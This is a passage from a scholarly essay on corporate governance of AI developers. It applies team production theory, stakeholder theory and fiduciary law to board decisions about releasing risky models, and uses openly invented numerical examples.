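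The people whose writing, pictures and code trained the models contributed something essential, but most of them made no firm-specific investment. They produced their work for other reasons, and any developer can train on it. They can't withdraw it from a model already trained on it, although publishers can refuse to license new material. Specialists whom a developer hires to write training examples are closer to the team, but if several developers want their expertise, their investment isn't specific to one firm either. A writer who never agreed to the use of her books may have a strong claim to payment under copyright law or as a matter of fairness, but team production theory doesn't give her one.

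### Is the public on the team?

Blair and Stout allow that a local community may belong to the team if, for example, it builds roads or schools to meet a company's needs. A town that pays for new infrastructure to attract a data center fits this description, but people elsewhere who might suffer from a dangerous model at first seem not to.

The best argument for including them is that shareholders usually get special treatment because they bear the residual risk, but they bear it only until the company's equity runs out. In the earlier release example, victims would go uncompensated for $9.1 trillion of the harm. In the worst accidents, then, the public bears most of the residual risk, and it has even less contractual protection than a researcher or a supplier. Bratton also describes the theory's objective broadly, citing a definition of efficient corporate governance that counts the payoffs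 of everyone involved, including third parties whom the company's actions may affect.

But Blair and Stout themselves define the corporation's interests more narrowly, as those of people who invest and agree to submit to the board. They place their theory in the contractual tradition because the members join voluntarily, each giving up control so that the others will invest. A person on another continent who bears some risk from a model has given up nothing in such an exchange, and promising her a share of the surplus would not persuade her to contribute more. If she could stop the project, the company would have to take account of her, but only through her government and in proportion to its power. The objection succeeds because bearing a risk, though a good reason for the law to protect someone, is not an investment in the firm.

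### Votes, enforcement and the missing goal

Critics doubt that directors are neutral, because only shareholders elect them and, normally, only shareholders can sue on the company's behalf. David Millon, like most corporate law scholars of the 1990s, thought shareholder primacy was the law's governing norm. Blair and Stout reply that someone has to hold the powers to elect and sue, and that shareholders are less likely to abuse them than a mixed electorate of creditors, executives and workers who each want something different. Shareholders also lack the everyday access to management that other contributors use to press their demands. In a company with many small shareholders, the directors control the nominations and so in effect elect themselves.

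That last reply depends on the company. Coates (1999), in *Measuring the Domain of Mediating Hierarchy*, found that the theory does not describe the many public companies dominated by managers or controlled by a single shareholder, and probably does not describe those open to a takeover. It may fit companies that have active outside directors and can delay takeovers. Gubler (2015), in *Testing the Normative Desirability of the Mediating Hierarch*, answered that later reforms had made boards more independent. But those reforms mainly loosened directors' ties to management and did nothing about controlling shareholders. Meta fits the theory badly because Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. Anthropic fits it better in one respect, because the trustees who can elect most of its directors are not investors, employees or suppliers.

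Meese (2002), in *The Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, challenged the economics of the theory. Firm-specific investments and the temptation to exploit them also exist in partnerships and private companies, yet Blair and Stout accept that the owners of those businesses keep control. Meese also argued that public companies protect other participants from some kinds of exploitation while leaving shareholders more exposed. Blair and Stout explain the difference between private and public companies by arguing that founders keep a company private while one group's contribution matters most, and go public when they need large commitments from others. That is plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have needed far more money than their founders could supply. But companies also go public simply to raise cash or to let early investors sell, so a listing is weak evidence that the contributors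 wanted an arbiter.

Another difficulty is that no contributor can enforce the division. Blair and Stout intended this, because if employees, creditors and suppliers could all sue, each would threaten to do so to extract concessions, which is the behavior the board is supposed to prevent. Contributors can still threaten to leave, but that threat is weakest for those with the largest firm-specific investments, because they lose the most by going. A supplier with a custom-built data center can't bargain as hard as a star researcher with offers from three rivals, unless its contract protects it.

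Jensen's objection to giving managers several goals applies to a neutral arbiter too. Bratton replies that a board can still use the share price as an imperfect measure of performance. It reflects only the shareholders' part of the surplus, so the board should consider it together with other evidence. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a company is healthy, but it doesn't help directors decide whether the supplier's share should be $57 million or $41 million.

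The courts have also given directors a goal, usually profit rather than the one Blair and Stout propose. In *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed directors facing a takeover bid to consider its effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the wider community. A year later it narrowed that permission in *Revlon*. Gubler concludes that the theory is right about who decides but almost certainly wrong about how they must decide. He argues that even if judges rarely enforce the profit goal, directors absorb it from their lawyers, their pay in company stock and the threat of a takeover.

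### When the strongest contributors want profit

Blair and Stout expected employees and shareholders to want different things from a board, but paying employees in stock brings their interests closer together. *Amoral Drift* calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" when they own equity and are hard to replace. Start-ups create superstakeholders because they have little cash and can offer a share of future profits instead. In February 2024, OpenAI employees could sell stock at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, some outside investors considered marking their stakes down to zero, so the employees who threatened to leave also stood to lose a great deal of money.

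The earlier release example shows how stock can change an employee's mind. The release would raise the value of the developer's shares by about 2.2% but carry a 1% chance of making them worthless. Suppose a researcher would also lose $2 million of future earnings if the company collapsed, because some of her skills are useful only there. If she earns only a salary, the release costs her $20,000 on average, so she has a reason to oppose it. If she also owns $10 million of stock, she gains about $222,000 from the release and loses $120,000 on average from the risk, so she has a reason to support it. If researchers, suppliers and investors all owned stock, the board would have few disputes among them to arbitrate.

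Developers could change these incentives. *Amoral Drift* suggests tying the number of shares employees receive to the company's safety record, perhaps as measured by an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. But such awards usually cover three years, and some harms may take much longer to appear. The chapter also discusses bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals. These would raise money to pay staff in cash, but few investors may want to buy them.

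Team production theory explains why investors might accept a board they can't command, and it can sometimes support a promise about safety. Suppose a researcher turns down a better-paid job because a developer has promised to test its models thoroughly, and then spends five years on methods that are useful only there. Abandoning the tests would take away part of what persuaded her to invest those years, so a board that arbitrates honestly has a reason to keep them even if dropping them would raise the share price. But the public, which benefits from her bargain, is not a party to it, so if she and her colleagues later accept more stock in return for weaker tests, the board can agree without breaching any duty it has under the theory.

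## Stakeholder theory: directors weigh everyone affected

Supporters of stakeholder theory think directors should weigh the interests of everyone the company affects. That includes a person on another continent whom an AI model might harm, though she has no place on Blair and Stout's team because she has invested nothing in the developer. Supporters disagree about why those interests matter and whether directors must act on them, so a release can be acceptable under one version of the theory and forbidden under another.

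### How the idea developed

Adolf Berle, a law professor at Columbia, wrote in 1931 that directors hold all their powers in trust for the shareholders. He worried about managers who used their control of large companies to enrich themselves. Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied in 1932 that the public was coming to see business corporations as institutions that perform a social service as well as make a profit. Dodd pointed to business leaders such as Owen Young of General Electric, who thought he had obligations to employees, customers and the public too.

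Berle answered that the law should not weaken the duty to shareholders until somebody could offer "a clear and reasonably enforceable scheme of responsibilities to someone else". Until then, he feared, managers released from that duty would in practice answer to no one. In 1954 he conceded that events had settled the argument in Dodd's favor, at least for the time being, but his demand for an enforceable scheme is still the hardest test for stakeholder theory.

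The management scholar R. Edward Freeman gave the theory its best-known definition in *Strategic Management* (1984), where stakeholders are all the people and groups that can help or hinder an organization in pursuing its purpose, or that feel the effects when it does so. This includes people who can affect an AI developer, such as a chip supplier, and people who can only be affected by it, such as a farmer who has never used a computer but might die in a pandemic that somebody designed with the developer's model. Freeman was writing about strategy, and he accepted that some companies would have to count terrorist groups as stakeholders. His definition is sensible advice about whom to watch, but directors cannot use it as a list of the people whose welfare they should serve.

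In 1995, Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston distinguished a descriptive claim, that managers do pay attention to stakeholders, from an instrumental claim, that doing so makes companies more successful, and a normative claim, that stakeholders' interests have value in themselves. They considered the normative claim fundamental, partly because they found the evidence for the instrumental one inadequate. In their view, people are stakeholders because of the harms and benefits they may experience, whether or not they have any influence, so the farmer is a stakeholder too.

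These claims produce three versions of the theory when turned into rules for directors. Under the instrumental version, directors treat stakeholders well because doing so is profitable. Under the pluralist version, directors must give weight to stakeholders' interests for their own sake. Under the permissive version, they may do so but are not required to.

### A profitable release that endangers strangers

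The hypothetical release from the discussion of shareholder primacy shows how much these versions differ. It leaves shareholders $11 billion better off on average, but has a 1% chance of causing harm that would leave $9.1 trillion uncompensated, an expected loss of $91 billion. Suppose that loss falls entirely on people who are neither customers nor employees.

An instrumental board asks what hurting these people would cost the company. It should refuse the release if doing so would also drive away researchers and customers worth more than $11 billion, and approve it if the release remains profitable after every such effect is counted. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, conclude that this version of stakeholder theory is the same as shareholder primacy, since both recommend the same decision in every case. The economist Alex Edmans has defended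 it as a useful reminder, because effects on stakeholders are often intangible and uncertain. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that nobody proposes to remind directors about brands or patents, which are also hard to value. Even if Edmans is right, a reminder would only correct the board's estimate of shareholders' gains, and the board would still not count the $91 billion.

A permissive board may approve or refuse the release. Either decision is lawful, so the theory gives the public no assurance.

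A pluralist board has to decide how much a dollar of loss to strangers counts compared with a dollar of gain to shareholders. If that weight is w, the board should refuse the release when w × $91 billion exceeds $11 billion, that is, when w is above about 0.12. A board that counts everyone equally will refuse, and so will one that values a stranger's dollar at only 20 cents. A board that values it at 10 cents will approve the release and can truthfully report that it weighed the strangers' interests. Only the pluralist version can require a board to refuse a profitable release, but it doesn't specify what w should be.

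Equal weights would not settle every case either. Suppose the model would also give its users benefits worth $85 billion more than they pay for it. Everyone's gains would then exceed everyone's losses by $5 billion, so a board that goes by the total will approve the release, but one that thinks it wrong to risk strangers' lives for customers' convenience will refuse. Bebchuk and Tallarita complain that stakeholder theorists rarely say whether directors should maximize total welfare or care how it is distributed. They also ask whether people in distant countries, a competitor's employees and future customers count.

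Mayer (2020), in *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism*, answers that boards face trade-offs under shareholder governance too, and that judging them is a basic function of a board. This is true, but it does not answer Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection that, without a method for making the trade-offs, everything depends on how directors use their discretion. Legislators have already tested this by giving directors such discretion.

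### The legal forms of permission and instrumental duty

In the 1980s and early 1990s, most US states passed constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider people other than shareholders, some only when somebody wants to buy the company and others in any decision. Thirty-two were in force at the end of 2019. Thirty-one list employees and customers, but only 13 mention society and two mention the environment. Fourteen let directors consider groups or factors that the statute does not list.

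Legislators said they wanted to protect workers and towns from hostile takeovers. Managers who feared losing their own jobs lobbied for the statutes, often with union support. In Pennsylvania, a Democratic state senator called the proposal "big business legislation" but argued it would also protect constituents who worked in factories.

The statutes give these constituents no right to sue. Georgia's expressly denies that any group has a right to be considered. In practice, shareholders are the most likely to challenge a board, and constituency statutes give directors a defense against them. Connecticut used to require directors to consider other groups, but in 2010 its legislature changed "shall" to "may". Delaware never adopted such a statute. Nevada did, so when xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation there in 2024, its directors no longer had to consider society but were still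 free to.

The United Kingdom chose the instrumental version. Section 172 of its Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. In doing so, they must have regard to matters such as long-term consequences, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. If a company is set up for other purposes, its directors must promote those instead. DeepMind's British company is subject to section 172, but Alphabet owns all its shares, so "the shareholders as a whole" means Alphabet.

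British directors owe this duty to the company. A shareholder can bring a derivative claim, which is a suit on the company's behalf, with a court's permission, but an employee or neighbor who owns no shares cannot. In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental law group that owned 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court for permission to sue its directors over their climate strategy. The court refused, partly because balancing competing considerations is a management decision that judges are badly placed to make.

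Legal systems may differ less than these rules suggest. *The Perils of a Stakeholderist Corporate Law Reform* (Gatti and Ondersma, 2023) quotes a draft from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of US law. According to the draft, a corporation's core objective everywhere is to increase its economic value, and jurisdictions differ over whether that value is for shareholders alone or for a broader group. On that description, even the broader group can claim only a share of the value the company creates, which doesn't address the farmer's complaint about what the company destroys.

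### For whom directors bargained

Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined how directors used the freedom that constituency statutes gave them. They studied sales of public companies to private equity firms, which usually borrow heavily to buy a company and have strong incentives to maximize its financial returns. Such sales are risky for employees. Earlier research had found that employment at public companies fell 13% in the two years after a buyout, relative to comparable companies.

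The sample contained 110 sales worth at least $50 million each, announced between 2000 and 2019. The companies were incorporated in 17 states whose statutes applied automatically. Bebchuk and colleagues read the merger agreements and the documents sent to shareholders to see what each group received. The directors had time and leverage to bargain. The median negotiation lasted almost six months, and the buyer improved its offer in 78% of the sales.

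| What the deal provided | All 110 sales | 20 largest sales |
|---|---|---|
| Median premium for shareholders over the earlier share price | 25% | 16% |
| Median total paid to executives in connection with their jobs | $8.05 million | $40.88 million |
| Commitment to keep the chief executive or other top executives | 33% | 45% |
| Limits on firing employees | 3% | 0% |
| Pay and benefits kept for a time for employees who stayed | 68% | 90% |
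| Pledge to keep the headquarters where it was | 8% | 15% |
| Pledge to continue local investment or philanthropy | 4% | 10% |
| Protection for customers | 1% | 0% |
| Protection for suppliers, creditors or the environment | 0% | 0% |

Even the protections in the table were weak. The promise to maintain pay and benefits typically lasted a year and did not stop the buyer from firing employees. In 94% of the sales, the agreement also barred employees and other outsiders from enforcing its terms.

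Bebchuk and colleagues tested several explanations for these results. The 37 sales in four states whose statutes expressly reject priority for shareholders looked much the same as the rest, so doubt about whether directors could put stakeholders first does not explain the results. Fear of the *Revlon* duty to get the highest price does not explain them either, because 95% of the 58 sales in six states whose courts had rejected that duty still had no limits on firing. Directors also had room to bargain. In 30 sales the premium was above 25% and holders of more than 70% of the shares voted in favor, so shareholders would probably have accepted a little less, yet almost none of these deals protected anyone else. The 16 sales from 2017 to 2019, when executives often talked about stakeholders, protected them no better.

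Bebchuk and colleagues favor an explanation based on incentives. Directors and executives own shares, shareholders elect the board, and a protection that costs the buyer money may reduce what the sellers get. This fits the results well, but the study may underestimate how well directors treat stakeholders in ordinary times, because directors who will soon leave after a cash sale no longer need employees' goodwill, while those of a continuing company do. The need for goodwill helps employees and customers more than strangers, whose goodwill is worth little to a company at any time.

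The study also covers only completed sales, and some boards may have used their freedom to turn buyers away. Bebchuk and colleagues find this implausible, because a board that cared about employees could have negotiated protections for them and still kept the gains from the sale. Their argument is convincing for layoffs, which a contract can limit, but weaker for AI safety. A board that expected a buyer to rush dangerous models to market might reasonably refuse to sell, because an enforceable promise to be careful is hard to write.

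### Whether companies meant what they signed

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a statement in which 181 of them promised to "deliver value" to all their stakeholders. Newspapers described it as a historic change. Bebchuk and Tallarita reasoned that chief executives who expected the promise to bring major changes would have asked their boards to approve it, as they would for a large acquisition, so the two wrote to 173 signatory companies to ask who had made the decision.

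Forty-eight companies gave a clear answer. In 47 of them (98%), the chief executive had approved the statement without a board vote, though two added that the chief executive had consulted the board or usually did so. Only one board had approved it. The 98% figure is imprecise because most companies did not answer, but boards that had voted for the statement would have had little reason to hide it. Companies may also have skipped a vote because they believed they already treated stakeholders well. JPMorgan, whose chief executive chaired the Roundtable, took this position in response to a shareholder proposal about what would change. Whether the companies were insincere or believed they were already doing enough, stakeholders had little reason to expect the statement to change anything.

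In a follow-up, Bebchuk and Tallarita examined company documents and concluded that the statement "did not represent a meaningful commitment", according to Board Agenda's *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement mostly for show says study* (2021). They thought the statement might mainly protect executives from shareholders and discourage new regulation.

### The defenders, and firms with a binding mission

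Martin Lipton, the lawyer who invented the poison pill, has argued since 1979 that directors should be free to reject a takeover that would hurt people other than shareholders. *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (Lipton, Silk and colleagues, 2020) objects that Bebchuk is attacking positions that influential institutions have committed to, but this does not answer evidence that such commitments change little. *Stakeholder Corporate Governance* (2019), a memo from Lipton's law firm, Wachtell Lipton, makes the more substantial argument that leaving the protection of stakeholders to government would lead to "state corporatism or socialism". Yet *The Enduring Nexus Between Value and Values* (Lipton, Rosenblum and Cain) recommends stakeholder governance as the best path to "sustainable business success", an instrumental reason that gives directors no grounds to protect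 strangers whom a company can profitably endanger.

Bebchuk and Tallarita fear that stakeholder governance makes regulation less likely by raising false hopes, though nobody has measured the size of this effect. The law professor Aneil Kovvali disputes that reformers face such a "stark choice" between changing companies from within and regulating them from outside. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) see a similar danger in AI, warning in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that unusual company structures could give regulators a false sense of security. They also doubt that regulation alone will be enough, because governments may know too little about the technology or want it for military use.

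Mayer and Leo Strine, the former Delaware chief justice, think constituency statutes failed partly because they were optional. They want the law to require directors to balance interests, and expect that boards would come to accept the duty even if judges rarely enforced it. Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt this because directors' incentives would not change. They add that mandatory rules produced no different results in their study with Kastiel, but only one of its 110 sales took place under a mandatory statute, which is too few to show whether requiring directors to balance interests works better than permitting it.

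We learn even less from the studies about companies with a binding mission. Bebchuk and Tallarita did not examine benefit corporations, which include Delaware's PBCs. They expect such companies to disappoint because shareholders still elect the directors and judges still defer to those directors. Their prediction is reasonable where investors choose the board and pay it in stock, but much less secure where they do not. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also think a benefit corporation's stated purpose does little by itself, but they are more hopeful about giving outsiders power over the board, as Anthropic's trust does. They suggest that employees or AI safety organizations could choose some directors. No director in the private equity study is known to have owed a seat to such a group, so the study cannot show how a director chosen that way would have bargained.

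### Answerable to everyone

Trust law is the best evidence against the general claim, made by critics since Berle, that a director answerable to everyone is answerable to no one. Trustees often serve people whose interests conflict, and courts require them to treat those people impartially.

In *Dennis v. Rhode Island Hospital Trust* (1984), a bank managed a trust that paid its income to a woman's living descendants and would later give the property to the descendants who survived. The trust's main assets were interests in three old commercial buildings in Providence, worth more than $300,000 in 1920. The bank kept collecting rent while the area declined, and eventually sold the interests for $185,000. A federal appeals court agreed that the bank had favored the people receiving income over those who would inherit, and that it should have sold by 1950 and had to compensate the trust. The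 judges could recognize this unfairness without a formula for weighing one generation's interests against another's.

A company's stakeholders are in a weaker position than that family. The will named the two groups of descendants and set what each should receive, both wanted money, and either could sue. Under stakeholder theory, the list of beneficiaries is open, their shares are not fixed, and directors have to compare profits with lives. These differences would make judicial review less precise but not useless. A judge could not determine whether a stranger's dollar should count for 12 cents or 50, but she could find that a board that never estimated strangers' losses had given them no weight. Somebody would have to bring the case, though, and neither constituency statutes nor section 172 gives strangers the right to do so.

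## Can anyone owe a fiduciary duty to all of humanity?

OpenAI's 2018 Charter goes further than stakeholder theory by putting humanity first. Altman likewise told Congress in May 2023 that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quoted this testimony in arguing that OpenAI's directors owed the public an enforceable duty. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, finds it hard to see how such a broad duty could bind anyone.

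Latsonas compares it with the duty in *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), a New York case about two men who shared a lease. Shortly before the lease ended, the landlord offered Salmon a more valuable one, which he took without telling Meinhard. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Salmon owed his partner the "punctilio of an honor the most sensitive" and had to share the opportunity.

A director of OpenAI's nonprofit who took one of its opportunities for herself would be as clearly in the wrong as Salmon was. The number of beneficiaries makes no difference to this part of the duty of loyalty. *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2016) points out that the rules against conflicts of interest and unauthorized profits ignore motive, so a fiduciary can break them in good faith. OpenAI's original certificate contained a precise rule of this kind, which said that none of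 its income or assets could ever go to the benefit of a director or any other private person.

Latsonas's doubt is more serious for the other part of loyalty, the duty to advance humanity's interests.

### A trust with nobody to enforce it

Ann Cracherode, an Englishwoman who died in 1802, left about £30,000 for the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he thought best. Her cousins challenged the gift in *Morice v Bishop of Durham*. Sir William Grant declared it void in 1804, and Lord Eldon upheld his decision the next year. Cracherode had not meant the bishop to keep the money, but no judge could have told whether he was spending it properly, so it went to her relatives.

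Grant gave the classic statement of the beneficiary principle, under which a private trust must have identifiable beneficiaries who can hold the trustee to account. In his words, there must be "somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance". Eldon explained that a court must be able to correct a bad trustee, and to carry out the trust itself if the trustee dies.

A private trust for all eight billion people would fail because the class is too large. In *McPhail v Doulton* (1970), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed trustees to choose among a large class of people as long as it is possible to say whether any given person is a member. Humanity meets that requirement, since every living person belongs to it. But Lord Wilberforce added that some classes are too wide for a trust to be workable, and gave all the residents of Greater London as an example. In 1986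 an English court rejected a trust for the roughly 2.5 million inhabitants of West Yorkshire for this reason.

But Grant made an exception for charity. A charitable gift is valid however general its purpose, and a public official, usually the attorney general, can enforce it. Cracherode's gift failed because "benevolence and liberality" included more than the law counts as charity.

In *Fiduciary Governance*, Miller and Gold (2015) build a general theory on this exception, distinguishing fiduciaries who serve persons from those who serve purposes. A lawyer has nothing to do without a client, but a trustee of a charity that promotes family literacy can do her job without knowing who will learn to read. Miller and Gold therefore define a fiduciary as someone with discretionary power to pursue either another person's significant practical interests or "an abstract other-regarding purpose".

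A fiduciary who serves a purpose has "standalone duties", which bind her even though she doesn't owe them to anyone in particular and no one has a matching personal right. If the purpose is to teach children to read, for example, a child who can't read has no right to a place in the literacy program. Altman's statement to Congress makes sense if "beneficiary" has this loose meaning, so that the nonprofit's directors must work for humanity's benefit but no individual can demand a share of it.

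Purposes also outlast people, which suits a duty meant to cover future generations. Miller and Gold mention the King's School in Canterbury, which dates from the sixth century, as the product of England's oldest charitable trust. If a purpose becomes obsolete, a court can replace it with a similar one. A court could do this for a nineteenth-century trust for retired fire-wagon horses, and might one day do it for a charity whose purpose refers to a technology that has changed radically.

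English courts strike down most private trusts for non-charitable purposes, but some jurisdictions, including Delaware, allow them by statute. The founder of such a trust can usually name someone to enforce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust, so its trustees serve a stated purpose rather than specific beneficiaries.

A fiduciary duty can therefore exist without a claimant, and the beneficiary principle is no objection to a duty to pursue humanity's benefit. But Eldon's worry about control applies to purposes too. He discussed an earlier gift to promote the happiness of mankind by distributing books, and said he would have been inclined to uphold it. A judge could have taken happiness to mean the kind that religious and virtuous books promote. Because the founder had named a method, a judge could also have checked whether the trustees were buying books.

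OpenAI's mission specifies a technology and a result, but not how to achieve that result. Its president, Greg Brockman, once said that the true mission was not to build AGI but for AGI "to go well for humanity". Directors could pursue that mission by building AGI, helping a competitor or campaigning for a pause, and a judge would struggle to find that any of these breached their duty.

### When one person's cure is another's risk

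Even directors who want nothing but humanity's good have to decide between people. Suppose a new AI model would speed up the development of medical treatments. If the developer releases it now instead of testing it for another year, the treatments will save one million people who would otherwise die while waiting. But an early release also adds a 0.1% chance that somebody will use the model to create a disease that never goes away. The disease would kill 800 million people who are now alive and, over the following century, 1.2 billion people who are not yet born. (All the numbers are invented.)

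The early release would save one million lives but cause, on average, 800,000 deaths among people now alive and 1.2 million among people born later. Whether it benefits humanity depends on how the board weighs people born later against people now alive.

| How the board ranks people's interests | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Count only people now alive | Release | Saves 200,000 more lives than it costs |
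| Count everyone equally | Wait | Costs 1 million more lives than it saves |
| Count future deaths for 2% less with each year of delay | Wait | Losses equal to about 1.25 million present deaths |
| Count future deaths for 4% less with each year of delay | Release | Losses equal to about 970,000 present deaths |
| Put those with the most to lose first | Release | Patients face almost certain death, other living people a risk of 1 in 10,000 |
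| Treat causing a death as twice as bad as failing to prevent one | Wait | The deaths it would cause outweigh those it would prevent, even among the living |

(The two rows with a yearly reduction are calculated as if all the future deaths happen 50 years from now.) Serious people defend each of these rankings. If the disease would kill everyone, the board would also have to decide whether people who are never born have lost anything, a question philosophers dispute.

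Trust law has a partial answer in the duty of impartiality, which the Rhode Island bank breached. Miller and Gold cite Fox-Decent's view that when beneficiaries' interests conflict, the duty of loyalty becomes duties of fairness and reasonableness. Unborn people are no special obstacle, since family trusts regularly provide for future descendants and a court can appoint someone to represent them.

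Impartiality would require the board to estimate what the release would do to patients, to other living people and to future people, without leaving out a group because its members are unable to complain. A director with shares in a company that will sell the treatments should not take part. Criddle and Fox-Decent say a careful fiduciary must at least clarify the problem, find out which actions are permissible, weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each, and arrive at an objectively reasonable justification. This procedure could change the outcome, because a board that looked at other options might find that giving the model only to vetted medical researchers would save most of the patients at a much lower risk.

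The law professors Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob argue that a loyal fiduciary must act for the right reasons, out of commitment to the person or purpose she serves. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that her motives don't matter legally. She may act out of fear of a lawsuit, provided that she does her job carefully and in good faith. If Leib and Galoob were right, a duty to humanity would be nearly impossible to verify, because a judge could read the minutes of the directors' meetings but couldn't find out whether the directors cared about humanity.

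But impartiality does not determine which row of the table the board should choose. In trust law it means fair treatment in light of the trust's terms, not equal treatment, and "benefits all of humanity" contains no instructions like those in the Rhode Island will. A board that considered everyone and recorded its reasons would have met the duty whether it released the model or waited.

Miller and Gold doubt that a duty to treat beneficiaries fairly can apply to purposes, because nobody can be unfair to a purpose. Treating humanity's benefit as a purpose avoids the beneficiary principle, but it may then seem that directors owe people no duty of fairness. The best answer is that OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all" of humanity, so directors who ignored future people, or everyone in poor countries, would be failing to pursue the purpose itself. Anthropic's reference to humanity's long-term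 benefit is a little more helpful because it implies that future people count, though not how much.

The same problem arises in government. Leib and two colleagues imagined a New Jersey state legislator who might be a fiduciary for her constituents, the whole state, the nation or future generations, and they thought she had to know which. Miller and Gold would ask instead what purposes her office has and how the public can hold her to them. Their approach helps with a purpose like environmental protection, which can be defined without saying whom it benefits, but it helps much less when the purpose is to benefit people, because somebody still has to decide who those people are and how to choose between them.

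### Nobody chose these directors to act for humanity

A trustee gets authority from the person who set up the trust, and a legislator gets it from voters, but humanity has never appointed an AI developer's board. Governments also act for millions of people who never individually agreed to it, so a defense of a fiduciary duty to humanity would naturally start with the theory that states are fiduciaries.

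Criddle and Fox-Decent have developed that theory furthest. They begin with the principle that people are equals, so no one may dictate terms to anyone else. As they explain in *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle, 2018), a person can violate this principle by using others as mere tools, or just by holding arbitrary power over them, even if she never abuses it. On the Kantian version of the argument, being reasonable and acting in good faith does not excuse her.

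States are supposed to solve this problem by governing everyone under common rules, but they can dominate people too. In Criddle and Fox-Decent's account, international law therefore allows states to hold public power only if they use it in the name of, or on behalf of, every person subject to it. A policy is legitimate only if people could see it that way. A law requiring health warnings on cigarette packets passes this test, even though it limits manufacturers' freedom of expression. Torture and genocide always fail, because no one could carry them out on behalf of the victims.

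The theory also extends to foreigners. International law divides the earth's surface among states, so a refugee whom every state turned away would be trespassing wherever she stood. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that this division can be legitimate for her only if states agree not to send refugees back to danger. In this sense, each state is a fiduciary for both its own people and humanity. In *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law* (2026), they add that states must work together on matters of common concern even when no treaty requires it.

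The theory does not support adding AI developers to the list of humanity's fiduciaries, although they too have power over people who cannot escape it. A state gets its public powers from international law and, if it is a democracy, has to answer to voters and courts. A developer is a private company, incorporated in Delaware and funded by investors. When its board exposes everyone on earth to a 0.1% chance of a new disease, even with good intentions, it is a private party imposing terms on its equals, which Criddle and Fox-Decent say public authority exists to prevent.

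The history of trusteeship is another reason for suspicion. Colonial governments often called themselves trustees for the people they ruled, and the Covenant of the League of Nations described the welfare of colonized peoples as "a sacred trust of civilisation". Many of those peoples wanted to govern themselves rather than have a better trustee. A company that calls itself humanity's fiduciary may likewise be claiming a right to decide on humanity's behalf.

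The best reply is that a fiduciary can have duties toward people without having authority over them. The law makes parents fiduciaries even though children do not choose their parents. Founders of charities don't ask permission from the people they hope to help. Miller and Gold note that when a founder creates a mandate to benefit a group, the fiduciary may act for the group's benefit but has no authority to make decisions for its members. If she represents anyone, she represents the founder.

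This reply preserves the duty by narrowing it. OpenAI's directors would control powerful models whether or not they had a duty to humanity, and nobody needs humanity's permission to accept limits on how they use their own power. But the directors cannot consent to risks on other people's behalf. In the medical case, the duty could give the board a reason to hold the model back, but not the right to accept the risk of a new disease for a farmer in Kenya by claiming to represent her. Only a public authority could give that consent, if anyone can.

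The patients who die during the extra year of testing did not agree to the delay either. Their complaint is serious, but it differs from that of people harmed by a release. A developer that withholds the model leaves the patients where they would have been if it had never built the model, whereas releasing it creates a new danger for other people.

### Serving humanity and investors at once

The law professor Jack Balkin proposed in the mid-2010s that companies such as Facebook and Google be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to the people whose data they collect. He compared them to doctors and lawyers, who also learn much about people who have to trust them.

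Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company with a fiduciary duty to its users would owe loyalty to two groups with conflicting interests. Facebook earned nearly all of its revenue from advertising, so its shareholders gained when users spent more time on the site and revealed more about themselves, whether or not this was good for the users. Its directors already owed loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If the company also had to be loyal to its users, the directors would constantly have to disappoint one side or the other. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, but practicing medicine does not ordinarily depend on working against the patient.

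Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that the company would owe a duty to its users, while its directors owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. Directors already have to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, and a statute making Facebook a fiduciary for its users would be another law they had to obey before considering profit.

Balkin is right that a company's duties to users and shareholders don't contradict each other once the law ranks the duty to users higher. Khan and Pozen's practical point is harder to answer. A strict duty to users would require Facebook to give up much of its business, while one that prohibited only the worst betrayals might add little to existing consumer protection.

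Balkin's reply relies on a statute, which is its main weakness when applied to AI developers. No legislature has imposed a general duty of loyalty to humanity on them. They have announced it themselves, and a company cannot cancel its directors' duties to shareholders by publishing a mission statement. Alphabet's directors therefore have to treat Google DeepMind's promise to benefit humanity as a way of serving Alphabet's shareholders. OpenAI's original nonprofit did not have this problem, because it had no shareholders. A PBC falls between the two, since its directors have what Miller and Gold call a hybrid mandate to serve both persons and a purpose. They doubt that this mandate can fit traditional ideas of loyalty without distortion.

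A single person can also face this conflict. Miller and Gold suggest that a fiduciary who serves a purpose should refuse any new position that might undermine her pursuit of it. By that standard, the overlap between OpenAI's two boards is a problem, and annual training doesn't remove the conflict. OpenAI's safety clause removes it on safety and security issues, where it requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only the mission. On everything else, including prices and products, they still have to serve investors too.

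### Three versions of the duty

"A fiduciary duty to humanity" can mean at least three things, and the objections do not damage them equally.

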